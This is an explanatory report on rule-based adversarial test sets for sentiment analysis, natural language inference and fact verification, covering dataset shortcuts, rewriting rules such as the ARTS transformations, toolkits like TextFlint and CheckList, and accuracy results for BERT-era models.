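# Rule-based adversarial test sets for language understanding: reversed sentiment, swapped antonyms and symmetric evidence pairs

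## The three tasks, their datasets and the shortcuts models learn

A rule-based adversarial test set consists of existing test examples that researchers have rewritten under a fixed rule. The rule changes either the words that decide the answer or words that should make no difference, and it also determines the correct answer to each rewritten example. A model should get the rewritten examples right about as often as the originals if it uses the deciding words, but less often if it relies on something else in the text. Researchers in natural language processing took up this kind of test in the late 2010s, when it emerged that models could score well on standard benchmarks while ignoring half of the input. Programs generate most of the sets, but people wrote the new examples in the best-known set for fact verification by hand, following a fixed scheme.

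Much of this work concerns aspect-based sentiment analysis, natural language inference and fact verification. In each task, a model reads one or two short texts and picks a label from a short list. Developers *fine-tune* the model by training it further on labelled examples of the task (the training split), then measure its accuracy on examples it has not seen (the test split). The standard dataset for each task contains a *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with the label in that dataset but does not make the label correct.

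### Sentiment towards one thing in a review

Aspect-based sentiment analysis means judging how a writer feels about one named thing in a text. *SemEval-2014 Task 4* (2014), by Pontiki, Papageorgiou and colleagues, gives the example "I hated their fajitas, but their salads were great", where the correct answer is negative for the fajitas and positive for the salads. The *target aspect* is the thing the model has to judge, and anything else the sentence evaluates is a *non-target aspect*.

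SemEval is a series of competitions in which research teams work on the same data. For the 2014 round, the organisers took sentences from customer reviews of restaurants and laptops, about 3,000 of each for training and 800 of each for testing. These sentences are *natural data* because customers wrote them for their own purposes. A graduate student marked the aspects and their sentiment, and an expert linguist checked the early batches and helped with doubtful cases. The labels were positive, negative, neutral and "conflict" (both positive and negative), though later users often drop "conflict". A sentence that names several aspects yields several test items.

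The test sentences were bound to resemble the training sentences. According to QCRI's *Task Description*, the organisers' competition page on a Qatari research institute's site, the laptop test data was a reserved part of the same collection. The restaurant test reviews were new, but the organisers annotated them in the same way.

Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020) found in *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries* that every aspect in the sentence, such as the burgers or the fries, has the same sentiment in 83.9% of the laptop test items and 79.6% of the restaurant ones. The count seems to include sentences with only one aspect, where there is nothing to mix up. A model could therefore get at least 83.9% of the laptop items right by judging the overall sentiment of each sentence perfectly, without knowing which aspect it was asked about. That is higher than the 78.53% scored by the best model they tested.

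They also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, on the sentences without the target aspect. It reached 73.04% on laptops and 80.62% on restaurants. BERT with the aspect reached 77.59% and 83.04%, so supplying the aspect added less than five points on laptops and less than three on restaurants. Guessing "positive" every time would have scored about 53% and 65%.

Only 59 laptop test items and 122 restaurant test items can expose the problem, because only in these does the target's sentiment differ from that of every other aspect. On these items, the best model's score fell to 59.32% for laptops and from 86.70% to 63.93% for restaurants. With 59 items, each answer moves the score by 1.7 points, which is too coarse for comparing models.

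### Natural language inference

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis is true given the premise, *contradiction* if it is false, and *neutral* if the premise does not determine whether it is true. For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport".

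That pair comes from the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Its premises are captions of photographs. About 2,500 online workers saw captions without the photos and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs, including 10,000 for development (used to check models while building them) and 10,000 for testing. For about a tenth of the pairs, including all the development and test pairs, four more workers each chose a label, and the label chosen by a majority of the five workers became the official one.

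SNLI covers only things that people photograph. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, which adds 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone calls. The writing task is nearly the same as SNLI's. The training split contains five of the genres. The "matched" test set uses those same five, and the "mismatched" test set uses the other five.

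Both datasets keep premises separate, so no caption or source sentence appears in both the training and test data. This prevents a model from benefiting from premises it has already seen. But the same pool of workers wrote the training and test hypotheses under the same instructions, so the workers' writing habits appear in both.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave the traces of these habits their usual name, *annotation artefacts*. A worker who needs a false sentence quickly can add "not", or write that the person in the photo is asleep. For a sentence that might be true, the worker can add a purpose, such as saying that a woman selling bamboo sticks does it to provide for her family. For a true sentence, the worker can replace a specific word with a general one. The instructions may have encouraged some of this.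 SNLI's writers saw only one worked example, based on the caption "Two dogs are running through a field". Its true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and its possible one described puppies running to catch a stick. Words like "animal" and "outdoors" turned out to be strong signs of entailment in the data, and purpose clauses a sign of neutral.

How much a single word gives away is easy to calculate. For a word *w* and a label *l*, the conditional probability is

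p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

that is, the share of the word's occurrences that fall in hypotheses with that label. With three equally common labels, an uninformative word scores about 0.33. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found a contradiction score of 1.00 for "Nobody" in SNLI, over 52 occurrences, and 0.88 for "sleeping", over 108.

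Negation is only one cue of many, and Gururangan and colleagues point out that even the most informative words are not very frequent. To measure all the cues together, both groups trained a *hypothesis-only model*, a classifier that is given the hypothesis without the premise. If the label depended on how the two sentences relate, such a model should do little better than always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, where that guess is right 34.3% of the time, the classifier from Gururangan and colleagues scored 67.0% and the one from Poliak and colleagues scored 69.0%. Poliak and colleagues beat the most-common-label guess on six of the ten NLI datasets they tried. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people were asked to write the hypotheses.

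Some of that success may be legitimate, because a reader could also label some hypotheses from general knowledge, without the premise. In one of the ten datasets, for example, the hypothesis-only model correctly accepted that experts were sentient and rejected that a campaign was sentient. But general knowledge doesn't seem to explain why "Nobody" would be a sign of contradiction.

A classifier that sees only the hypothesis shows that the shortcut exists, but the evidence that models with access to both sentences use it is more indirect. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into items that their hypothesis-only model got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"). The strongest of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. This gap is consistent with heavy reliance on artefacts, but the hard items may also be harder for other reasons. *Stress Test Evaluation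 for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) provides more direct evidence. Its error analysis of 100 mistakes by a leading MultiNLI model attributes 13% to strong negation words that pushed the prediction towards contradiction. In one example, the premise is that enthusiasm for a Broadway production "dwindles", and the hypothesis is that the production is "no longer enthusiastically attended". The hypothesis follows from the premise, but the model predicted contradiction.

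These models are outdated, but the datasets are still used unchanged. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top contradiction cues for a hypothesis-only model on SNLI. Having language models write the hypotheses does not obviously help. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on such data. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses also did better on other language models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that text from different language models shares its own patterns.

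The hypothesis-only check has since become a test for new datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two instruction-tuned models scored between 21% and 29% without the premise, below the 33.3% expected from chance. The 2018 classifiers were trained on examples from the dataset being tested, so they could learn its quirks. If the two newer models had no such training, their low scores are only weak evidence that a trained classifier would find no quirks to exploit.

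### Fact verification

Fact verification resembles NLI, with a claim in place of the hypothesis and evidence in place of the premise. The system judges whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In the full task, the system must first find the evidence, but the test sets in this report mostly supply it and test only the judgement.

The main dataset is FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), which has 185,445 claims checked against Wikipedia. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) describe two stages of annotation in *FEVER*. In the first, annotators wrote claims based on a Wikipedia sentence and then altered them in six ways, such as paraphrasing, negating, or replacing a person or place with another. In the second, annotators labelled each claim and picked out the sentences that justified the label, without knowing which sentence the claim had come from. In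 one of the paper's examples, the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". The guidelines were strict about insufficient evidence, so a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships.

Thorne and colleagues anticipated the negation problem. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim without adding "not", so the team redesigned the interface to highlight alterations containing that word. They also split the data by Wikipedia page, so that claims from the same page never appeared in both training and test data. Again, this separates the topics, but the training and test claims still share the same writing habits.

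The countermeasures were not enough. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT as a *claim-only model*, which is given no evidence and is the counterpart of a hypothesis-only model. It reached 61.7% accuracy on the three-way development set, where the labels are balanced and guessing gets 33.3%. A leading system that used the evidence scored only 8 points higher. Negating phrases in the claims, such as "did not", correlated with the refuted label in both the training and development data.

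BERT might already know some of the answers, because it learned from Wikipedia before fine-tuning. To check how much this knowledge helps, Schuster and colleagues trained an older kind of network on the claims twice. It scored 57.3% with pretrained word representations, which carry some knowledge of the world, and 54.1% with random ones. Knowledge of the world seems to account for a few points, so most of the margin over guessing must come from elsewhere.

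### Why test accuracy cannot separate a shortcut from the skill

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes the general argument with a toy problem, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the two shapes also differ in location and number of white pixels, so a classifier could use shape, location or pixel count. All three rules do well on test pictures from the same source, and the score doesn't show which one the classifier uses. The network in the example had learned location.

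The same holds for text. If a shortcut gives the right answer on 80% of the examples from some source, a model that follows it will score about 80% on any test set from that source. A larger test set would just make that estimate more precise. Only examples on which the shortcut and the intended rule disagree can show which one the model follows, and these are a minority because the shortcut is usually right. "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" can't show this, because both rules answer "positive" for the burgers.

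The usual remedy is to test *out-of-distribution*, on data from a different source or process than the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines test data as out-of-distribution when the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y differs between training and test. In the special case of *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but P(Y | X), the correct labelling of any given input, does not. Rewritten test sets mostly aim for this case, changing the mix of sentences while keeping the same standard for a correct answer. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) treats rewriting a text as a way to simulate out-of-distribution data. For models pretrained on huge text collections, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) counts the pretraining data as a third distribution to compare with. A test set can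 be new relative to the fine-tuning data and still resemble text from pretraining.

However, an out-of-distribution test set exposes a shortcut only if the shift breaks the link between the shortcut and the label. MultiNLI's mismatched test set has genres that never occur in training, but the hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues did almost as well on it (52.3%) as on the matched set (53.9%), because the workers who wrote the hypotheses had the same habits in the new genres. A *challenge set* is a test set built to contain cases on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

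The easiest way to get a test set where these shortcuts fail is to filter an existing one, as with the "hard" part of SNLI. But filtering can create a new shortcut. Removing contradictions that contain "no", for example, leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, so it becomes a cue for those labels. Gururangan and colleagues thought it better to balance the cues across the labels than to remove them. One way to do that is to write new examples that keep the cue but change the correct answer.

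## How a rewriting rule fixes the label of the new example

A new test example needs a correct label, and asking people to label every one is slow. A fixed rewriting rule, or *transformation*, avoids most of that work by deriving the new label from the one that people gave the original. If the original is a pair (x, y) of a text and its label, the new example is

(t(x), g(y)),

where t is the edit to the text and g is the matching change to the label. The edit is usually the easy part. The harder part is making sure that g is right for every sentence the rule edits, when nobody reads most of them.

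### From one sentence to a new test item

Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *TextFlint*, use the sentence "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" to illustrate their rules for aspect-based sentiment analysis. With the burgers as the target aspect, the label is positive. A rule that reverses the sentiment towards the target takes five steps:

1. Choose a source example. It has to contain something that the rule can edit. "We ordered burgers" would not do, because no word in it expresses an opinion.
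2. Find the words that decide the answer. Here that means "tasty" and not "crispy". A program can tell them apart with a parser, which works out which adjective belongs to which noun.
3. Take a replacement from a word list or a template. A common source is WordNet, a database of English words that records synonyms and antonyms. In this case "terrible" replaces "tasty", and "but" replaces "and" because the two halves of the sentence now disagree. The result is "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries".
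4. Compute the new label. Reversing positive gives negative.
5. Filter the output. TextFlint, the toolkit that Gui and colleagues built, can score a new sentence by how predictable it is to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which helps to catch garbled text. It can also measure how many words have changed and how close the meaning is to the original.

None of these filters checks whether "negative" is the right label. Step 4 relies on an assumption about language that sometimes fails. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) gives an example from natural language inference. The premise that the weather is great and we should go out and have fun entails that we should have some outdoor activities. Replacing "great" with "bad" makes the premise odd, but the entailment still holds because it depends on the second half of the sentence. A rule that labeled every antonym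 swap a contradiction would mislabel this pair.

Rule writers reduce the risk by choosing source examples carefully. Chen and colleagues left out neutral pairs because swapping in an antonym may well leave a neutral pair neutral. Gui and colleagues kept only the 847 restaurant-review test items with obvious opinion words.

### Keeping the label, changing it or building it in

Another TextFlint rule turns the same sentence into "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries". The burgers are still tasty, so the label stays positive. This transformation is *label-preserving*. The earlier transformation, which made the burgers terrible, is *label-changing*, meaning that it changes the correct answer to a different, known one.

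Whether the label changes depends on the task as well as the edit. If the target aspect were the fries, "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" would keep its positive label. Swapping an adjective for its antonym often reverses the sentiment, but the new word is still an adjective, so the correct part-of-speech tags stay the same.

The way an example is built can also determine its label, even when there is no original example. In the template "{positive adjective} burgers, but {negative adjective} fries", the correct label for the burgers is positive whichever adjectives the program inserts.

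*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapts ideas from software testing into CheckList, a method and tool with three types of test that roughly match these three kinds of label. An *invariance test* applies a label-preserving edit, and the model fails if its answer changes. A *directional expectation test* applies an edit that should move the answer in a known direction. A *minimum functionality test* is a batch of simple examples whose labels the test's author sets when writing them, often with a template. For example, the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" gives 12 negative sentences from two negations, two verbs and three things.

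Simple sentences like these can expose failures that don't show up in benchmark results. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews. It correctly classified 91.5% of the benchmark items containing a negation but failed on 84.8% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

The match with the three kinds of label is only rough because a directional test does not always need a label. If someone adds "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline, the sentiment should not become more positive, whatever it was before. In 2019 Google's commercial sentiment system failed 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase like this to unlabeled tweets.

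Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication: if a certain relation holds between the inputs, another must hold between the outputs. For a paraphrase, it is

x₂ paraphrases x₁ ⇒ f(x₁) = f(x₂),

where f is the model. In their example, GPT-4 answered "neutral" to an inference pair and "entailment" to a paraphrase of it. At least one answer must be wrong, and a program can detect that without knowing which.

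Checking only the relation between a model's two answers is a weaker test. When the answers must match, a model that makes the same mistake twice passes. When they only have to differ, a three-label task leaves two possible answers for the new example, whereas a label-changing transformation determines which one is correct.

Rule writers can disagree about the correct label. One TextFlint rule turns "I love NLP" into "I don't hate NLP" and treats the meaning as unchanged. CheckList accepts either positive or neutral for a similar sentence, "The food is not poor". CheckList's choice seems safer, because not hating something is much weaker than loving it.

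### Why one kind of edit is not enough

A model that always answers "positive" passes every invariance test for sentiment, because its answer never changes, but its low accuracy on the original examples would reveal the problem. A model that follows a shortcut that is often right is harder to detect. The hypothesis-only classifiers for SNLI got about two thirds of the test set right without seeing the premise, so they would get a perfect score on any invariance test that edits only premises.

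A label-changing edit to the premise exposes classifiers that use only the hypothesis. The same hypothesis now appears with two premises and two different labels, but a hypothesis-only classifier gives both pairs the same answer, so it can get at most one right.

Label-changing edits have the opposite weakness. A model that changed its answer whenever the wording changed would pass every test that only requires a different answer. One rule in Cho and colleagues' catalogue adds a negation to the hypothesis, which reverses the correct answer. A model that predicts contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains "not" would also do very well on entailed pairs edited this way. Detecting this shortcut requires examples with "not" in the hypothesis and a label other than contradiction.

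Chen and colleagues call a model *fickle* if its answer changes when it shouldn't and *obstinate* if its answer stays the same when it should change. They found that reducing one fault can worsen the other. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI while randomly swapping words for synonyms, to teach it that such swaps don't matter. This training cut the success rate of attacks that use synonyms to change a correct answer from 36% to 11%. But the success rate of the opposite attack, finding an antonym that left the answer unchanged, rose from 56% to 63%, which a test using only synonyms would have missed. Some of those unchanged answers were probably right, as in the weather example, both before and after the training.

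### Rules compared with search and with human editing

A *search-based attack* also edits test examples, but it chooses the edits based on the tested model's answers. *TextAttack* (2020), which presents a software framework for such attacks, divides each attack into four parts. A transformation proposes edits, constraints rule out unsuitable ones, a goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded, and a search method picks what to try next. A fixed rule has only the transformation and perhaps some constraints.

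The attack TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, begins by deleting one word at a time. If the model still gives the correct label Y after the deletion, the importance of the word w in a text X is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w),

where F_Y is the model's score for Y. TextFooler then takes the most important word and looks up as many as 50 near-synonyms. It keeps those that are the same part of speech and leave the sentence similar enough by an automatic measure, and runs the model on each version. If one of them changes the answer, the attack is over. If none does, TextFooler keeps the replacement that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word. It cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%.

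Many of these successes may be due more to poor synonyms than to weaknesses in BERT. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had crowd workers rate 100 replacements in context from each of four attacks. For TextFooler, only 24% scored above "somewhat agree" on whether the meaning stayed the same. An attack usually replaces several words, and every replacement has to preserve the meaning. With two replacements, the chance of that is 0.24², or about 6%. By this calculation, between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve the meaning. A change of meaning doesn't always change the label, so the share of wrong labels could be much lower. Fixed rules can also produce poor synonyms, but unlike these attacks, they don't select the ones on which the model fails.

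People can edit the examples by hand instead of using a rule. A *contrast set* is a small group of nearly identical examples with different labels, usually written by experts. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). In one negative film review, a director's efforts "add up to so very little", and in the positive version they "come to fruition", a change that no antonym list would supply. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original film reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones. The researchers' own accuracy was nearly the same on both (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edited reviews were not simply harder to read.

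Gardner and colleagues argue that, in most cases, a program that could reliably change a text's label would already have to be able to do the task. Fixed rules avoid this requirement by leaving out most texts. A program can reverse "tasty" without being able to understand every review, but it has to skip reviews in which no single word expresses the opinion.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, started from the label instead. To create *counterfactually augmented data*, they gave crowd workers a text and a new target label, and asked them to make the label fit, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessary. For inference pairs, three other workers then checked each label, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The instructions leave the choice of words open. When two workers edited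 the same film review, they both changed only about a quarter of the positions that either one changed.

| Method | Cost | Control over the edit | Coverage | Uses the tested model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Writing the program, then almost nothing per example | High: every edit follows the same rule | Only texts with words the rule can handle | No |
| Search-based attack (Jin and colleagues) | With BERT, 166 model calls for a 20-word review and 1,134 for a 215-word one | Low: the model's scores steer the edits | Most texts, but only edits meant to preserve the label | Yes |
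| Contrast sets (Gardner and colleagues) | Mostly 1–3 minutes of expert time per example, or 17–50 hours per 1,000 | High: experts choose what to test | Whatever the experts think of, up to about 1,000 examples per dataset | No |
| Counterfactually augmented data (Kaushik and colleagues) | 4–5 minutes and $0.65 per edit, plus $0.15 per check; $10,778.14 in total | Medium: the label is set, the wording is free | Most texts that a crowd worker can edit | No |

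A search-based attack uses the tested model to choose its edits, so each model gets a different set and there is no single fixed test for comparing models. Fixed rules and contrast sets do provide one, but they are not fully independent of existing models either. Gardner and colleagues warn that people who write a test after a dataset has been in use for years may aim it at weaknesses they already know about.

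### Toolkits

TextFlint packages the rules as software. It has 20 general transformations, such as typos and synonym swaps, and 60 task-specific ones, including both burger rules. None of these queries the tested model, though the toolkit also includes 16 search-based attacks that do. Gui and colleagues applied the transformations to 24 existing datasets for 12 tasks and released 6,903 new datasets. Applying each of the 80 transformations once to every dataset would produce only 1,920, so most of the new datasets must come from combinations and variants. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many different abilities the toolkit tests. Human raters scored samples from every transformation for grammar and plausibility, but not for whether the label was right.

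The toolkit *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) offers four kinds of test through one interface: subsets of existing data, transformations, attacks and separate test sets. It counts the "hard" part of SNLI as a subset. Its transformations are not limited to fixed rules and include the edits that Kaushik and colleagues collected from crowd workers.

In newer tools, language models often do part of the rewriting. Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers and implemented 36, using ordinary code for simple edits and a language model for harder ones such as paraphrases. *LLMORPH* (2026) presents the resulting software as an open toolkit. When the researchers checked 937 apparent failures by hand, only about 60% were real. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) uses fixed rules to check whether a sentence suits a change such as active to passive, and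 a language model to help make the change.

Tool builders have also started to check whether the edits work as intended. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses a language model to judge 100 examples of each edit on each benchmark, and three experts also label samples of the riskiest edits, such as typos and deleted words. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a toolkit of 68 edits, with a measurement of how well each one preserves meaning. But *perturber*, *Brittlebench* and *Same Meaning, Different Scores* all concentrate on edits that should not change the answer, so a model that ignored the words that determine the answer could be tested on all three without its score dropping.

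## Reversing the sentiment of reviews

The burger sentences come from the Aspect Robustness Test Set (ARTS), which Xing and colleagues built to test whether a sentiment model classifies the sentiment toward the right aspect. ARTS starts from the SemEval-2014 test data without the "conflict" items, which leaves 638 laptop items and 1,120 restaurant items. Three rewriting rules expand these sets to 1,877 and 3,530 items, including the originals. A program applied the rules, and two native speakers then checked the results and corrected the faulty ones.

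### The three rules

RevTgt ("reverse target") reverses the opinion of the target aspect, so the correct answer changes. Other researchers had already marked the words that express this opinion in the SemEval sentences, and the program looks up their antonyms in WordNet. WordNet covers every sense of a word, so many of these antonyms don't fit the sentence. The program therefore keeps only those with the same part of speech as the original, prefers words that already occur in the dataset, and picks one at random. An antonym for the wrong sense can still pass this filter. For a laptop's weight, the program replaced "light" with "dark", which is also an adjective, and a human checker had to correct it.

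When an opinion has no suitable antonym, the program negates the opinion word or the nearest verb, so "The menu changes seasonally" becomes "The menu does not change seasonally". Finally, it sets the conjunction between two opinions to "and" if they now agree or "but" if they disagree.

RevNon ("reverse non-target") leaves the opinion of the target unchanged and edits the opinions of the other aspects. If another aspect has the same sentiment as the target, the program reverses that sentiment by the same method as in RevTgt. If another aspect already has the opposite sentiment, the program strengthens that sentiment with a word such as "very" or "extremely". One of Xing and colleagues' examples praises the food and the price but calls the service poor. With the food as the target, the price becomes "unreasonable" and the service "extremely poor". The answer stays positive because the food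 is still great.

AddDiff ("add different") leaves the test review's text unchanged and appends one to three phrases to the end. The program uses a parser to extract these phrases, such as "tables are uncomfortably close", from the dataset's reviews. The phrases must be about aspects that the test review does not mention, and their sentiment must differ from the target's. Customers wrote them, so they are natural enough on their own, but a fine-tuned model may have been trained on some of them.

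*DINER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a case study that applies all three rules to one restaurant review. The original review is "The food is top notch, the service is attentive, and the atmosphere is great", and the target is the food. The last column gives the answers of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT but with more pretraining, which Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on the original SemEval data.

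| Rule | Change to the review | Correct answer for the food | RoBERTa's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Positive | Positive |
| RevTgt | The food is "nasty", and "but" follows | Negative | Negative |
| RevNon | "the service is heedless, but the atmosphere is not great" | Positive | Negative |
| AddDiff | "but music is too heavy, waiters is angry and staff is arrogant" at the end | Positive | Negative |

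RoBERTa correctly predicted negative sentiment toward the food when the food became nasty, but it made the same prediction when only the service, the atmosphere or the music got worse. The sentences are clumsy, since few customers would call service "heedless", and the "but" in the RevNon version joins two complaints, which the conjunction rule should have prevented. Still, a reader could easily tell what the writer thought of the food.

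AddDiff works on every item. RevTgt needs words that express an opinion of the target, which only 466 laptop items and 846 restaurant items have. RevNon also needs another aspect that is not neutral and has opinion words, so it applies to 135 laptop items and 444 restaurant items. On the 135 laptop items, each answer changes the score by 0.74 points.

Together, the rules raise the share of items in which every other aspect differs in sentiment from the target, from 9% to 38% for laptops and from 11% to 42% for restaurants. These items can expose a model that mixes up aspects.

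### Accuracy before and after each rule

Xing and colleagues trained nine models on the original SemEval data and tested them. Four are enough to show the main patterns. MemNet, a neural network from 2016, before BERT, gives each word in the sentence a weight depending on the aspect. BERT and BERT-Sent are the two versions described earlier, with and without the target aspect. BERT-PT is BERT with extra pretraining on Amazon and Yelp reviews.

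The table gives accuracy in percent before and after each rule. The "before" scores differ between columns because each rule applies to a different subset of the items.

| Model | RevTgt | RevNon | AddDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Laptops** | | | |
| MemNet | 72.10 → 28.33 | 82.22 → 79.26 | 64.42 → 56.58 |
| BERT-Sent | 78.76 → 59.44 | 88.15 → 42.22 | 73.04 → 34.64 |
| BERT | 83.05 → 65.02 | 93.33 → 71.85 | 77.59 → 71.00 |
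| BERT-PT | 82.40 → 60.09 | 93.33 → 83.70 | 78.53 → 75.71 |
| Average of all nine | 77.42 → 43.01 | 87.57 → 70.29 | 71.60 → 53.45 |
| **Restaurants** | | | |
| MemNet | 80.73 → 27.54 | 84.46 → 73.65 | 75.18 → 60.71 |
| BERT-Sent | 89.60 → 44.80 | 89.86 → 57.21 | 80.62 → 30.89 |
| BERT | 90.07 → 63.00 | 91.44 → 83.33 | 83.04 → 79.20 |
| BERT-PT | 92.20 → 72.81 | 92.57 → 81.76 | 86.70 → 80.27 |
| Average of all nine | 86.92 → 44.75 | 88.96 → 73.32 | 79.77 → 63.48 |

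BERT-Sent performs as expected of a model that ignores the aspect. It does well on the original items, but its accuracy falls by about half or more when the other aspects in laptop reviews are given the opposite sentiment to the target, or when AddDiff adds complaints about something else.

BERT-Sent does nearly as well as BERT-PT on RevTgt for laptops (59.44% and 60.09%), even though it isn't given the aspect as input. This is probably because 224 of the 466 laptop items mention only one aspect. Reversing the opinion of that aspect reverses the sentiment of the whole sentence, so a model that predicts overall sentiment can still get the item right. In the restaurant data, where only 263 of the 846 items have a single aspect, BERT-Sent trails BERT-PT by 28 points. RevTgt on laptops therefore mostly tests whether a model detects the reversed opinion, and much less whether it picks the right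 aspect.

AddDiff always puts the new text at the end, so a model that gives less weight to words far from the target could pass without working out which opinion belongs to which aspect. This may help explain the results of two other pre-BERT networks on laptop reviews. TD-LSTM, which processes the text before and after the target separately, lost 7 points, while AttLSTM, which has no such information about position, lost 28.

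### Why MemNet fails one rule and passes another

On laptop reviews, MemNet lost 44 points on RevTgt but only 3 on RevNon, where BERT lost 21. MemNet probably lost so little on RevNon because it hardly reacts to changes in the opinion words, so RevNon alone would make it look more robust than BERT.

Suppose a model ignores the edit and gives the same answer before and after it. If RevTgt changes the correct label of every item, each answer that was right before is now wrong. The only items that the model can get right afterwards are ones it got wrong before. With accuracy *a* before the edit and *b* after it,

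b ≤ 1 − a.

For MemNet on laptops, *a* is 72.10%, so a model that never changed its answers could score at most 27.90% after the reversal. MemNet scored 28.33%, two items above that limit. AttLSTM fell from 72.96% to 27.04%, exactly its limit, and GatedCNN, a third pre-BERT network, scored just below its own.

By the same arithmetic, a model must have reacted correctly, getting the item right both times, on at least *a* + *b* − 1 of the items. This minimum is 0.8305 + 0.6502 − 1, or about 48%, for BERT on laptops and less than half a percent for MemNet.

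These totals don't prove that MemNet kept its answers, since it could have switched from "positive" to "neutral" on many items, which would also be wrong. But the RevNon results also suggest that it kept them. The correct answers in RevNon stay the same after the edits, so a model that ignores the edits keeps its score, and MemNet got only four fewer items right out of 135. It probably did well on RevNon because it was insensitive to the edits, not because it identified them as irrelevant. The pattern is weaker on restaurants, where MemNet lost 11 points on RevNon and must have got at least 8% of the RevTgt items right both before and after the edits.

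In an extreme case, Wu and colleagues trained a model on the aspect names alone, without the reviews. This can work to some extent because more than half of the targets in the SemEval data occur with only one label. The model scored about the same on the original items, RevNon and AddDiff, and its score dropped only on RevTgt. It could not have understood any of the edits, because it never received the reviews.

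Training on reversed reviews can cause the opposite fault. In *Towards Robust Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis through Non-counterfactual Augmentations*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2023) added target-reversed reviews to the training data of RoBERTa-large. The model's accuracy on RevTgt for laptops rose from 61.46% to 74.16%, but its accuracy on RevNon fell from 83.70% to 55.11%. It seems to have learned to change its answer whenever an opinion word changes, whatever the word describes.

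Making a label-preserving test harder does not solve the problem. Xing and colleagues combined RevNon and AddDiff, so that all the original non-target aspects disagree with the target, as do up to three more added at the end of the review. On laptop reviews, BERT-Sent's accuracy fell from 88.15% to 11.85%, well below chance for three labels, because the overall sentiment now almost always gives the wrong answer. BERT fell from 93.33% to 68.15%, and BERT-PT from 93.33% to 78.52%.

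MemNet, however, only fell from 82.22% to 72.59%, so it beat BERT on the hardest test of this kind for laptops, even though BERT had scored more than twice as high on RevTgt. On restaurants, BERT did better on the combined test, falling to 76.58% while MemNet fell to 50.90%.

### Results on newer models

Fine-tuned models soon had little trouble with AddDiff, but RevTgt remained difficult. Without any special training, Liu and colleagues' RoBERTa-large lost only 2 points on AddDiff for laptops and gained slightly for restaurants. On RevTgt, it fell from 84.21% to 61.46% for laptops and from 92.84% to 64.04% for restaurants. These RevTgt scores are no real improvement on BERT's 65.02% and 63.00%.

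Some of the remaining errors may come from faulty test items. Liu and colleagues show an ARTS item that reads "3d rendering not slows it down considerably", which is labeled "positive" but which RoBERTa-large classified as "negative". The program had added "not" to reverse a complaint that 3D rendering slowed the computer down. The result is ungrammatical and, at best, weakly positive. But faulty items can't explain most of the errors, because the same model reached 74.16% on laptops and 82.27% on restaurants after training on target-reversed reviews.

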